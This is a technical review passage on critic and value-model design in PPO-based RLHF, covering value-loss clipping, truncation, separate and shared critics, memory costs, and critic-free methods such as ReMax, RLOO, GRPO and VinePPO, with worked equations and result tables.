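Baselines initializes each layer with an orthogonal matrix, which helps keep signals at a similar size as they pass through an untrained network. It also makes the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller than the critic's. Engstrom and colleagues found that this scheme improved PPO's best scores. Andrychowicz and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the small last layer. Its small weights make the first actions almost independent of the observation and centre them around zero, so a robot begins with gentle, varied movements.

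A language model's pretrained weights replace the initialization schemes used in control. Shrinking the last layer by a factor of 100 would make the initial policy choose almost uniformly among its roughly 100,000 tokens, which would destroy the skill that RLHF starts from. Only the critic's new output layer still needs to be initialized.

In RLHF, batched generation replaced parallel environments for advancing many rollouts in one pass through the network. When a game ends, a new one starts immediately and continues into the next batch, so every position in a control batch contains useful data. Text responses end at different lengths, so the example code in Lambert's book masks the positions after the end of each response when computing the loss.

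Running more robotics environments in parallel also meant collecting shorter segments from each, whereas generating more text responses at once doesn't shorten any of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues normally collected 2,048 steps from 256 environments, or only 8 steps from each. Adding environments sharply reduced performance on some robots, probably because the shorter segments relied more on bootstrapping. The ICLR Blog Track article argues that the time saved can outweigh the lost data efficiency, citing Brax, a fast simulator that can train a robot in one minute with 2,048 environments and 20-step segments.

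### Clipping the critic's loss

The clipped loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the critic's new prediction and one for the same prediction clipped to within ε of the old one. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_\theta} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \big|V_\theta - V^{\text{targ}}\big| < \big|V_{\text{clip}} - V^{\text{targ}}\big| \\ 2\big(V_\theta - V^{\text{targ}}\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

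where *V*<sub>clip</sub> is the clipped prediction. The table shows three cases with an old prediction of 1, a target of 5 and ε = 0.2.

| New prediction | Squared error | Squared error after clipping | Loss (the larger) | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15.21 | 15.21 | 15.21 | raises the prediction |
| 1.5 | 12.25 | 14.44 | 14.44 | none |
| 0.5 | 20.25 | 17.64 | 20.25 | raises the prediction |

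In the second case, the prediction is still far too low, but it has moved more than 0.2 towards the target, so it gets no further correction from this batch. If it moved by exactly 0.2 per batch, it would take 20 batches to reach 5. In the third case, the prediction has moved the wrong way, and the gradient still corrects it.

The policy needs clipping because its data goes out of date. The critic is fitted to fixed targets by regression, so there is less reason to clip its updates. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading malware detectors, says clipping improves stability when rewards are large or the critic has not yet converged. But clipping also slows the critic most in those situations.

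Another problem is that the same ε can be a loose or tight limit on the critic depending on the reward scale, because the critic's predictions are in units of reward. A probability ratio has no units, so ε = 0.2 always means a change of 20%. Baselines keeps the reward scale roughly constant by dividing the robots' rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum. The 2019 language-model code whitened its rewards instead. In the earlier example with 24-token responses, whitening multiplied the scores by about 4.9, so a limit of 0.2 corresponds to about 4% of the scores' standard deviation.

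This dependence on scale may explain some of the conflicting results. Engstrom and colleagues found that reward scaling helped on Walker2d, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing the critic's targets hurt performance there. Andrychowicz and colleagues had turned off critic clipping for that experiment and suggested that this might explain the difference.

*Back to Basics* (2024) reports that removing clipping from both the policy and the critic in RLHF experiments made no meaningful difference to learning. Because the experiments removed both together, they don't isolate the effect of clipping the critic, but they give no reason to keep doing it.

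Critic clipping probably spread because developers copied complete implementations. OpenAI's language-model code predates the 2020 ablations. The ICLR Blog Track article cites both negative findings but keeps the clipping to reproduce OpenAI's results. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of multi-turn tasks for language models, clips the critic and cites an earlier paper that did the same. However, the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a plain squared error, and Lambert notes that implementations have several options for this loss.

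### Time limits and truncated responses

Baselines treats a time limit as a true ending. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared this with using the critic's prediction at the limit and found no difference. They attribute this to the long limit of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of less than 1%, so an error at the limit barely affects the first half of the episode.

Language models have a similar problem when a response reaches the maximum length before the end-of-sequence token. With γ = 1, discounting does not limit the effect to the last few tokens. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the critic predicts 0.5 at the start of a response and 0.6 where it is cut off. At λ = 1, bootstrapping from the critic's last prediction gives the first token an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Treating the cut-off as a failure gives it 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which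 discourages reasoning that might have succeeded with more tokens.

However, the argument for bootstrapping is weaker for language models than in control. A robot has usually collected many real rewards by the time limit, but a truncated answer has none, so with bootstrapping its advantages would depend entirely on the critic. Unlike the CartPole state, the text so far also shows how much of the limit has been used. The model can therefore learn to finish in time. If users face the same limit, a truncated response is a failure. The mistake in Baselines recurs only if the training limit is shorter than the one in actual use.

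The 2019 code avoided bootstrapping by giving a fixed score of −1 to continuations with no period in the required range. GRPO and other critic-free methods have no value estimate to bootstrap from, so they must score a truncated response as it is, penalize it, or leave it out of the update.

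## Separate value models in RLHF, from 2020

In OpenAI's 2019 code, the critic shared the policy's network. The company's next RLHF project, which trained models to summarize Reddit posts in 2020, made the critic a separate transformer the same size as the policy. OpenAI said this kept critic updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training.

The zero-initialized value head in the 2019 code protected the policy only on the first step. If *h* is the hidden state that the two outputs share and the critic's prediction is *V* = *w* · *h* + *b*, the gradient of the critic's loss with respect to *h* is

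$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\, c_1 \big(V - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 = 2 c_1 \big(V - V^{\text{targ}}\big)\, w$$

As soon as *w* moves away from zero, this gradient reaches the layers that produce the text, while the prediction errors are still large.

OpenAI also compared separate policy and value networks with a shared one, a comparison it had not reported for OpenAI Five, and the separate networks clearly did better. Part of the gain may come from a better starting point, since a separate critic can start as a copy of the reward model, while a shared one has to start from the policy's weights.

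### Model sizes in InstructGPT

InstructGPT kept the separate critic but did not match its size to the policy's. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used one 6-billion-parameter (6B) reward model for every policy and initialized a 6B critic from it each time.

| Policy | Reward model | Critic | Critic's learning rate (millionths) | Policy learning rates tested (millionths) |
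|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 6B | 6B | 9 | 2.55 to 25.5 |
| 6B | 6B | 6B | 9 | 2.55 to 25.5 |
| 175B | 6B | 6B | 5 | 2.55 and 3.74 |

The critic was therefore almost five times as large as the smallest policy and 29 times smaller than the largest. Using the same critic made it easier to compare policies of different sizes. Ouyang and colleagues also considered 175B reward models, which might have predicted human choices better. But their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for a critic. A 175B reward model and critic would also have needed far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models led to equally strong policies.

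Separate networks also allow separate learning rates, whereas a shared network would need one rate that suits both the policy and the value model. The 1.3B and 6B policies diverged at every tested rate above 8.05e-6 unless the updates included pretraining text. The value model trained at 9e-6.

### Starting from the reward model

A reward model is a convenient starting point for the critic because the two can share the same architecture. In both models, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, so they could copy every weight from the reward model to the critic. The critic's predictions also started on the right scale, since its targets came from the same reward model.

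The two models nevertheless answer different questions. Ignoring the KL penalty and with γ = 1, the correct value of an unfinished response is the average score of the ways in which the current policy would complete it:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\ge t} \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

At the end of the response, there are no possible continuations left to average over, so the value equals the reward model's score. Earlier in the response, the two can differ widely. The reward model was trained only on complete responses, so its output partway through one is untrained. It may score half a sentence as if the policy had stopped there. Its score also can't depend on the policy, although the same opening has a higher value if the policy is likely to finish it well.

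The alternative is to start the critic from the supervised model and add a new output layer. This critic has already learned from the kind of text the policy writes, but its new layer contains no information about scores. It is the natural choice when a program checks the answers and there is no reward model to copy.

The invented example below shows how each start can give PPO the wrong advantages. A policy writes a four-token response that scores 1, as its responses to this prompt almost always do. No token did better or worse than expected, so every advantage should be zero. The calculation uses λ = 0.95.

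| Critic | Values before tokens 1 to 4 | Advantages of tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Copy of a reward model that treats each prefix as finished | −1, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 1.81, 1.90, 1.48, 0.50 |
| Supervised model with a new output layer at zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.86, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 |

If the whole batch were such responses, whitening would subtract the mean advantage and leave only the differences between tokens. With the critic copied from the reward model, the last token's advantage would become negative, and PPO would lower the probability of a good ending. With the new output layer, PPO would favour the later tokens over the earlier ones. With this critic, the early tokens of a long response would also get almost no credit for the final score.

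InstructGPT shows that starting the value model from the reward model can work, but not that it is the better choice. Ouyang and colleagues compared starting points for the reward model itself and got similar results from a pretrained GPT-3, a supervised model and a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks.

### Critic warm-up

Either critic can improve before the policy starts to rely on it. During critic warm-up, the policy generates responses but its parameters stay fixed, and only the critic trains on the resulting scores. Normal PPO begins once the critic's predictions are reasonable. *TPPO* (2026) uses 200 warm-up steps in one of its reasoning experiments. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its poor early predictions do not affect its targets.

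Warm-up is simplest with a separate critic. If the critic shares the policy's layers, training those layers changes the policy too, so warm-up can safely train only the output layer. But warm-up uses computation without improving the policy, and it is not always necessary, since some critics have been useful without it. Later work on long reasoning made critic pretraining a larger part of the method.

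### The memory cost of a second model

A model in training needs much more memory than a frozen one. The table's figures are based on 16-bit weights and gradients, a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and 32-bit values for Adam's two running averages. InstructGPT also used 16-bit weights with 32-bit master copies. A gigabyte here is a billion bytes.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 7 billion parameters |
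|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| **Model in training** | **16** | **112 GB** |
| **Frozen model (16-bit weight only)** | **2** | **14 GB** |

PPO with a 7B policy and a critic of the same size trains two models and keeps two more frozen, the reward model and the reference model:

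$$2 \times 112 + 2 \times 14 = 252 \text{ GB}$$

Removing the critic reduces the total by 44%, to 140 GB, which lowers the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs from four to two. If a program scores the responses and there is no KL penalty, neither frozen model is needed, and the critic takes up half of the remaining 224 GB. These totals omit the intermediate results of each pass through the network, which also take a lot of memory for long responses.

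By the same arithmetic, a 6B critic needs 96 GB of memory and a 175B critic would need 2,800 GB, which made the smaller critic attractive for InstructGPT's largest policy.

### Small critics

Critics as large as the policy later became the default for PPO on language models, and the computing resources they required were one reason for the move to critic-free methods. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) returned to smaller critics. They trained policies with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and took both policies and critics from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

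A single 0.6B critic, without warm-up, helped an 8B policy improve on its starting point, but PPO with a full-size critic did better. A 1.7B critic also worked for the 8B policy but could not reliably guide the 14B one, which needed a 4B critic. InstructGPT's results suggest that a smaller critic would be enough, since its critic had only 3% as many parameters as its largest policy. The tasks may explain the difference. InstructGPT's critic started from a model already trained to predict the reward, while Liu and colleagues' critics had to learn from sparse rewards on long solutions unlike those a small model would write.

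Liu and colleagues' solution was to average the predictions of two small critics. In control, critics usually differ because each starts from random weights. But two copies of the same pretrained model learned almost identical predictions from the same data, so averaging them achieved little. The researchers therefore split the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that both saw every prompt but learned from different answers. This made their average more useful. Splitting the data at random could have given the critics different prompts, which risked making their predictions diverge unpredictably.

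The full method, AsyPPO, also uses the difference between the two critics' predictions. It leaves the 20% of tokens where the predictions differ least out of the policy loss, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. It also leaves the 20% where they differ most out of the entropy bonus. With these changes, two 1.7B critics could guide the 14B policy, though two 4B critics did best. AsyPPO outperformed ordinary PPO by about 3% with the 8B and 14B policies and by more than 6% with the 4B policy. It reduced peak memory by about 20% and shortened each training step by about 20 seconds.

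The memory saving follows from the design, but the gain in accuracy is not good evidence that small critics are better than large ones. In a test with a 4B policy and 0.6B critics, omitting the tokens on which the critics agreed improved accuracy by about 6 points, which is similar to AsyPPO's whole lead over PPO at that policy size. Results also improved steadily as the critics got larger, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the largest critic that fits in memory. They tested only one model family, limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and wanted more random seeds.

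Control researchers had mostly tried to shrink the policy rather than the critic. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which a policy worked well with far fewer parameters than its critic. Language-model developers have more reason to shrink the critic, because the policy is their product and they discard the critic after training.

### Sharing the network again

Sharing the policy's network saves more memory than using a small separate critic, and the design has stayed in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes both designs as current practice in 2026 and says the value head is sometimes a small network with a hidden layer of 256 units instead of a single linear layer.

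*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares a critic that has its own transformer with one that shares the policy's, using OpenVLA, a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The two designs earned similar rewards, but training with the separate critic was 35% slower and used 83% more GPU memory. Rewards were highest and most stable when the value head's input was the hidden state at the first action token instead of the last. Each experiment used only two random seeds, so a small difference between the designs could have gone unnoticed.

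Another option is to share the network but block the critic's gradient. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a multimodal language model to navigate by sound and depth images, passes the hidden state to the value head but stops the gradient there. The critic's loss then changes only the value head, so it can't damage the policy even while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the returns. However, the critic must use features that were never trained to predict reward.

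Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, let both losses update the whole network. Their method has no value head. It reserves two entries in the model's vocabulary, *w*⁺ and *w*⁻, which the model can never generate, and computes the value of a text *c* from their logits:

$$V(c) = R_{\max}\, \frac{z_{w^+}(c) - z_{w^-}(c)}{\tau_v}$$

Here *z* is a logit, τ<sub>v</sub> is a fixed scale, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, which was 10 in the experiments. The model predicts a value, the remaining reward, before each of its turns in a conversation with an environment, and every token in the turn gets the same advantage. It also learns to predict the value after the turn. This second prediction isn't used to compute the advantage, but training on it improves the first.

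Liang and colleagues compared this design with PPO that used a separate critic and also computed advantages by turn. They tested both on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, and averaged each success rate over three seeds.

| Policy | ALFWorld, separate critic | ALFWorld, SAPO | WebShop, separate critic | WebShop, SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
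| 1.5B | 93.0% | 94.6% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| 7B | 95.8% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 14B | 97.9% | 98.7% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The differences are too small to favour either design, but in tests with the two smaller models, SAPO reduced peak memory by 15% to 36% and shortened each training iteration on ALFWorld by about 23%.

Sharing worked better when the critic's targets were scaled down. SAPO divides them by *R*<sub>max</sub>, which keeps the difference between the two logits small. In the ablations, removing this scaling lowered success on ALFWorld from 94.6% to 80.5% for the 1.5B model and from 96.1% to 85.7% for the 7B model, the largest drop from any single change. Liang and colleagues suggest that large targets distort the pretrained model's logits and interfere with the policy. A simpler explanation may be that targets ten times as large make the initial errors, and so the critic's gradients,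 about ten times as large. In that case, a smaller coefficient on the critic's loss might have prevented much of the harm.

Under either explanation, the critic's loss damaged the policy, so the concern from control about competing losses also applies to pretrained models. But the damage depends on the size of the critic's gradients, and SAPO kept them small enough to match the results of a separate critic. The other argument from control, that learning to predict reward gives the policy better features, has little support for pretrained models because the shared networks did not clearly outperform the separate ones.

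## Replacing the critic with sampled baselines, 2023–2025

Shrinking or sharing the critic reduces the compute and memory it needs, but from 2023 several research groups argued that language models could be trained without one. For text, the score of another response to the same prompt can serve as the baseline, so a second network doesn't have to learn it.

### ReMax

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) based its case for removing the critic on three differences between RLHF and tasks like the strategy game StarCraft II. First, simulation is fast in RLHF. A model with fewer than 7 billion parameters usually writes a response in under 10 seconds, while a game can take an hour. Second, everything outside the policy is deterministic, including the reward model's score for a given response. Third, the only reward comes at the end of the response. A critic is most useful when the environment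 is random or when rollouts are slow enough to be worth replacing with predictions, and neither is true of ordinary RLHF.

They first tried plain REINFORCE, with no critic and no baseline, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its gradients were very noisy and its rewards were poor. ReMax therefore generates a second response to each prompt by always choosing the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and subtracts that response's score:

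$$A = R(x, y) - R(x, y_{\text{greedy}})$$

The greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so subtracting its reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the greedy answer is correct, correct samples get an advantage of 0 and wrong ones get −1. If the greedy answer is wrong, correct samples get 1 and wrong ones get 0. The average update is the same in both cases, and it makes correct answers more likely.

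ReMax removes four of PPO's settings: the clip range, λ, the critic's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. With a 7B model, it used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO, close to the 44% calculated above for removing a full-size critic. It also ran about 1.6 times as fast, despite generating an extra response for each prompt. Li and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO, possibly because it was easier to tune.

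A month earlier, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) had already described a version of REINFORCE for language models, but that version still used a learned value function as its baseline.

### A response as a single action

*Back to Basics*, a 2024 paper from researchers at the AI company Cohere, argued more broadly that PPO's safeguards were designed for policies that start out random, whose gradients can be noisy enough to destroy what they have learned. A fine-tuned language model has a huge vocabulary but rarely uses most of it in any one position. In a Llama model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, the researchers found that after the first token of a response, the model gave about 60% of the probability to a single token and over 90% to the top 16. They expected this concentration to keep the gradient's variance low, so that accepting bias to reduce it further would not be worthwhile.

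In one experiment, a 7B Llama model was trained on dialogues with GAE's λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in λ. In the GAE experiments on robots, by contrast, the best values were usually a little below 1.

Removing clipping made no difference in these experiments, and removing the probability ratio as well slightly improved the reward. PPO had clipped less than 5% of the loss on average, because training took only two gradient steps per batch and every ratio is 1 at the first step. The results therefore don't show that clipping is unnecessary when training reuses data heavily.

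The researchers also argued that the whole response should count as one action, with the prompt as the only state. The reward applies to the complete response, and no environment intervenes between tokens. In practice, this means using one baseline per prompt instead of one per token.

To test this, they compared two simple methods. REINFORCE treated the response as one action and used the average of all past rewards as its baseline. The "vanilla policy gradient" treated each token as an action and used a critic as its baseline, with λ = 1 and no clipping. They also tested REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples *K* responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference response.

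| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with average reward | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, *K* = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, *K* = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

REINFORCE did slightly better than the vanilla policy gradient in all three tests, although its baseline was a single number shared by all prompts. Predicting a separate baseline for each token therefore brought no benefit on these tasks. This result is consistent with the failure of plain REINFORCE in the ReMax experiments, where it had no baseline. A crude baseline is enough when the starting policy is strong, but some baseline is still needed.

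The results for PPO are less convincing. In the Llama dialogues, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with *K* = 4. GPT-4 chose the more helpful response, so PPO's short answers probably lost many comparisons. They may also suggest a badly tuned run. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and RLOO also learned from two or four responses per prompt. The comparison is good evidence that simple methods work well for short chat responses and summaries, but not that PPO is 32 points worse.

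### The leave-one-out baseline and the group mean

RLOO uses a formula that Kool and colleagues published in 2019 in a paper called *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* The policy generates *K* responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The policy generates the responses independently, so the baseline for response *i* doesn't depend on response *i*, and the expected gradient is unchanged. Unlike ReMax, which only scores its greedy response, RLOO trains on every response it generates. With *K* = 2 the gradient becomes

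$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_1 - R_2)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

which raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their scores.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) appeared the same month in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its baseline is the average score of the whole group, including the response itself. Write this average as *R̄*. The scores of the other responses add up to *KR̄* − *R<sub>i</sub>*, so the RLOO advantage is

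$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{K\bar{R} - R_i}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big)$$

and therefore

$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{K-1}{K}\, A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$$

The example below has four responses, of which only the first is correct.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the others | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
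| RLOO advantage | 1 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Every number in the last row is three quarters of the RLOO advantage. The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action, because each response contributes 1/*K* of its own baseline. But this only multiplies the expected gradient by (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 0.5 for two responses, 0.94 for 16 and 0.98 for 64. If every prompt has the same number of responses, a higher learning rate makes up for the difference. Adam rescales gradients, so it makes this adjustment mostly unnecessary.

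The two methods differ only when GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes how much weight each prompt gets.

A sampled baseline is noisier than a perfect critic. If scores for a prompt have variance σ², subtracting the true expected score leaves an advantage with variance σ², while the RLOO advantage with *K* responses has variance σ²*K*/(*K* − 1). The RLOO variance is twice as large with two responses, but only a third larger with four and 7% larger with 16. Small groups therefore give a decent estimate of a prompt's difficulty, though more responses still reduce noise by averaging more gradients.

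### What GRPO kept from PPO

RLOO and ReMax returned to REINFORCE, whereas GRPO began with PPO and removed the critic. Its objective for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

where |*y<sub>i</sub>*| is the number of tokens in response *i* and *D<sub>i,t</sub>* is the KL penalty at each token.

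| Part of PPO | In GRPO |
|---|---|
| Critic and its loss | Dropped |
| GAE and λ | Dropped |
| Probability ratio and clipping | Kept |
| Normalized advantages | Kept, but computed within each prompt's group |
| KL penalty | Moved from the reward to the loss |

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for removing the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, and training it to be accurate at every token is hard when only the last token receives a score. The paper adds that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

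Leaving the KL penalty in the reward would have complicated the advantages, so GRPO subtracts it separately:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

The probabilities are those of the sampled token. The penalty's average over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, as with the log-ratio in OpenAI's 2019 code, but the penalty is never negative, while the log-ratio can be. The penalty is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193 if the policy has doubled a token's probability, and 2 − 0.693 − 1 = 0.307 if it has halved it.

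The gradient of this penalty is

$$\nabla D_{i,t} = \Big(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\Big)\nabla \log \pi_\theta$$

The first part averages to zero over tokens sampled from the current policy, and the second averages to −∑π<sub>ref</sub>∇log π<sub>θ</sub>. This is the gradient of *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>), which reverses the arguments of the divergence in the usual RLHF objective. Minimizing this divergence still pulls the policy towards the reference model, and the two divergences are nearly equal while the models are close.

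DeepSeek applied GRPO to a 7B model that it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions, sampling 64 responses per question during training. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so if that update was a single gradient step, clipping never took effect.

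According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), REINFORCE++ keeps the KL penalty in each token's reward and adds PPO's probability ratio so that it can make several updates from the same responses.

### DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning models in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the first of these, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned on example solutions. Programs checked the answers and their format. The model learned to write much longer solutions, in which it checked and revised its own work. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

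DeepSeek released the models publicly and published the method, GRPO, which used fewer computing resources than PPO with a full-size critic. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. R1 showed that a leading reasoning model could be trained without a critic, but it was not a test of GRPO against PPO.

RLOO also reached commercial products. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes it as the main RLHF algorithm for both Apple's on-device model and its server model.

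DeepSeek's researchers further objected to using a critic for long reasoning because the early text is a poor guide to the final reward. The model may later correct a mistake or abandon a sound approach. They also thought PPO's usual KL penalty could discourage long reasoning, because it adds up over all the tokens in a response.

Their direct comparison favours GRPO less than its later popularity might suggest. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter model, on MATH with both methods. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly caught up with λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, a residual 300 tokens later has a weight of about 0.0000002, so the early tokens of a long solution depend on the critic.

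This agrees with the λ test in *Back to Basics* and suggests that much of PPO's disadvantage came from a setting copied from robotics. The main argument for GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* is that PPO needed a second large model and careful tuning to perform about as well.

### The costs of groups

A critic learns from every prompt and can then make a prediction from a single response. Group sampling estimates each prompt's difficulty from scratch, which takes several responses. R1-Zero's training batches had 16 responses per question, so a batch of 512 responses covered only 32 questions. With a critic, the same batch could have covered 512.

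A group also provides no signal when every response gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, this happens in a group of *K* responses with probability *p*<sup>*K*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

| Success rate on the question | 4 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
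| 90% or 10% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% or 5% | 81.5% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 99% or 1% | 96.1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

Groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect don't bias the RLOO gradient, since the occasional mixed group produces a correspondingly large update, but they waste computation. The waste grows as training succeeds and more questions become easy. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but the policy still has to generate the discarded groups.

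The third drawback is that every token in a response gets the same advantage. Training therefore lowers the probability of every step in a solution with nine good steps and one fatal mistake, and it reinforces all of a bad argument that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess. These errors tend to cancel over many samples, because good steps occur more often in correct solutions, but until then they add noise. GRPO can avoid this by using a reward model to score each step, but that model must be able to judge unfinished reasoning. In this version, which *DeepSeekMath* also describes, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it.

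### VinePPO and the value of individual steps

Critic-free methods may have succeeded because credit for individual steps doesn't matter much for text, or because PPO's critic was too inaccurate to assign it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) gives strong evidence for the second explanation.

Their method keeps PPO but replaces the critic with more sampling. It splits a solution into reasoning steps and has the policy generate nine continuations from the start of each step. The share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value of that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, every token in the step gets an advantage of 5/9. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

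The idea comes from a "vine" version of TRPO in control, where it was rarely practical because few environments can restart from an arbitrary intermediate state. Restarting text generation only requires feeding in the unfinished response again.

To measure the critic's accuracy, Kazemnejad and colleagues generated 256 continuations from each step and treated their success rate as the true value. On MATH with a 7B model, the critic's predictions eventually came within 0.05 of this value 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% throughout training for the nine-sample estimates. The researchers then generated five next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave the best one the highest value. The critic's accuracy was close to chance (one in five) for most of training, while the sampled estimates were usually right.

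Standard diagnostics had not revealed the problem. The critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well by recognizing which questions the policy usually solves, while credit assignment depends on the harder task of comparing steps within one solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspected that it had memorized the openings, which resemble each other, and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed.

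More accurate value estimates led to better policies. The researchers trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in every case, ahead of PPO, RLOO and GRPO, and its lead was larger on the harder problems of MATH. It used the settings tuned for PPO, including λ, and changed only the value estimates, so its advantage over PPO is good evidence that credit assignment matters.

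| Compared with PPO | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | Up to 5 times as long | Up to twice as long |
| Gradient steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to reach it | 3 times less | 1.5 times less |

Some of VinePPO's lead over GRPO and RLOO may come from additional computation. All the methods trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also generated many continuations.

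These results also limit the claim that a response is a single action. Most steps in the MATH solutions had almost no effect on the chance of success, which helps explain why one advantage per response works at all. But a few steps changed that chance a lot, and a method that can identify them learns more from each solution. *Back to Basics* tested short summaries and chat responses, which may have fewer such steps.

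Kazemnejad and colleagues connect their result to a difference between control and text. In control, the policy starts out random and improves quickly from new experience, so it makes sense to use computation for more rollouts and accept a rough gradient. They argue that because a language model is already capable when this training begins, it is worth using more computation to make each update accurate.

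The compute required grows quickly with length, however. For a solution of ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step adds about 50 solutions' worth of text. If longer solutions have proportionally more steps, the extra text grows with the square of the length. R1-Zero's responses could run to 65,536 tokens. A learned critic can evaluate every token of such a response in one pass, so it would need much less compute if it could learn to tell good steps from bad ones.

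## Normalizing rewards and advantages, 2023–2026

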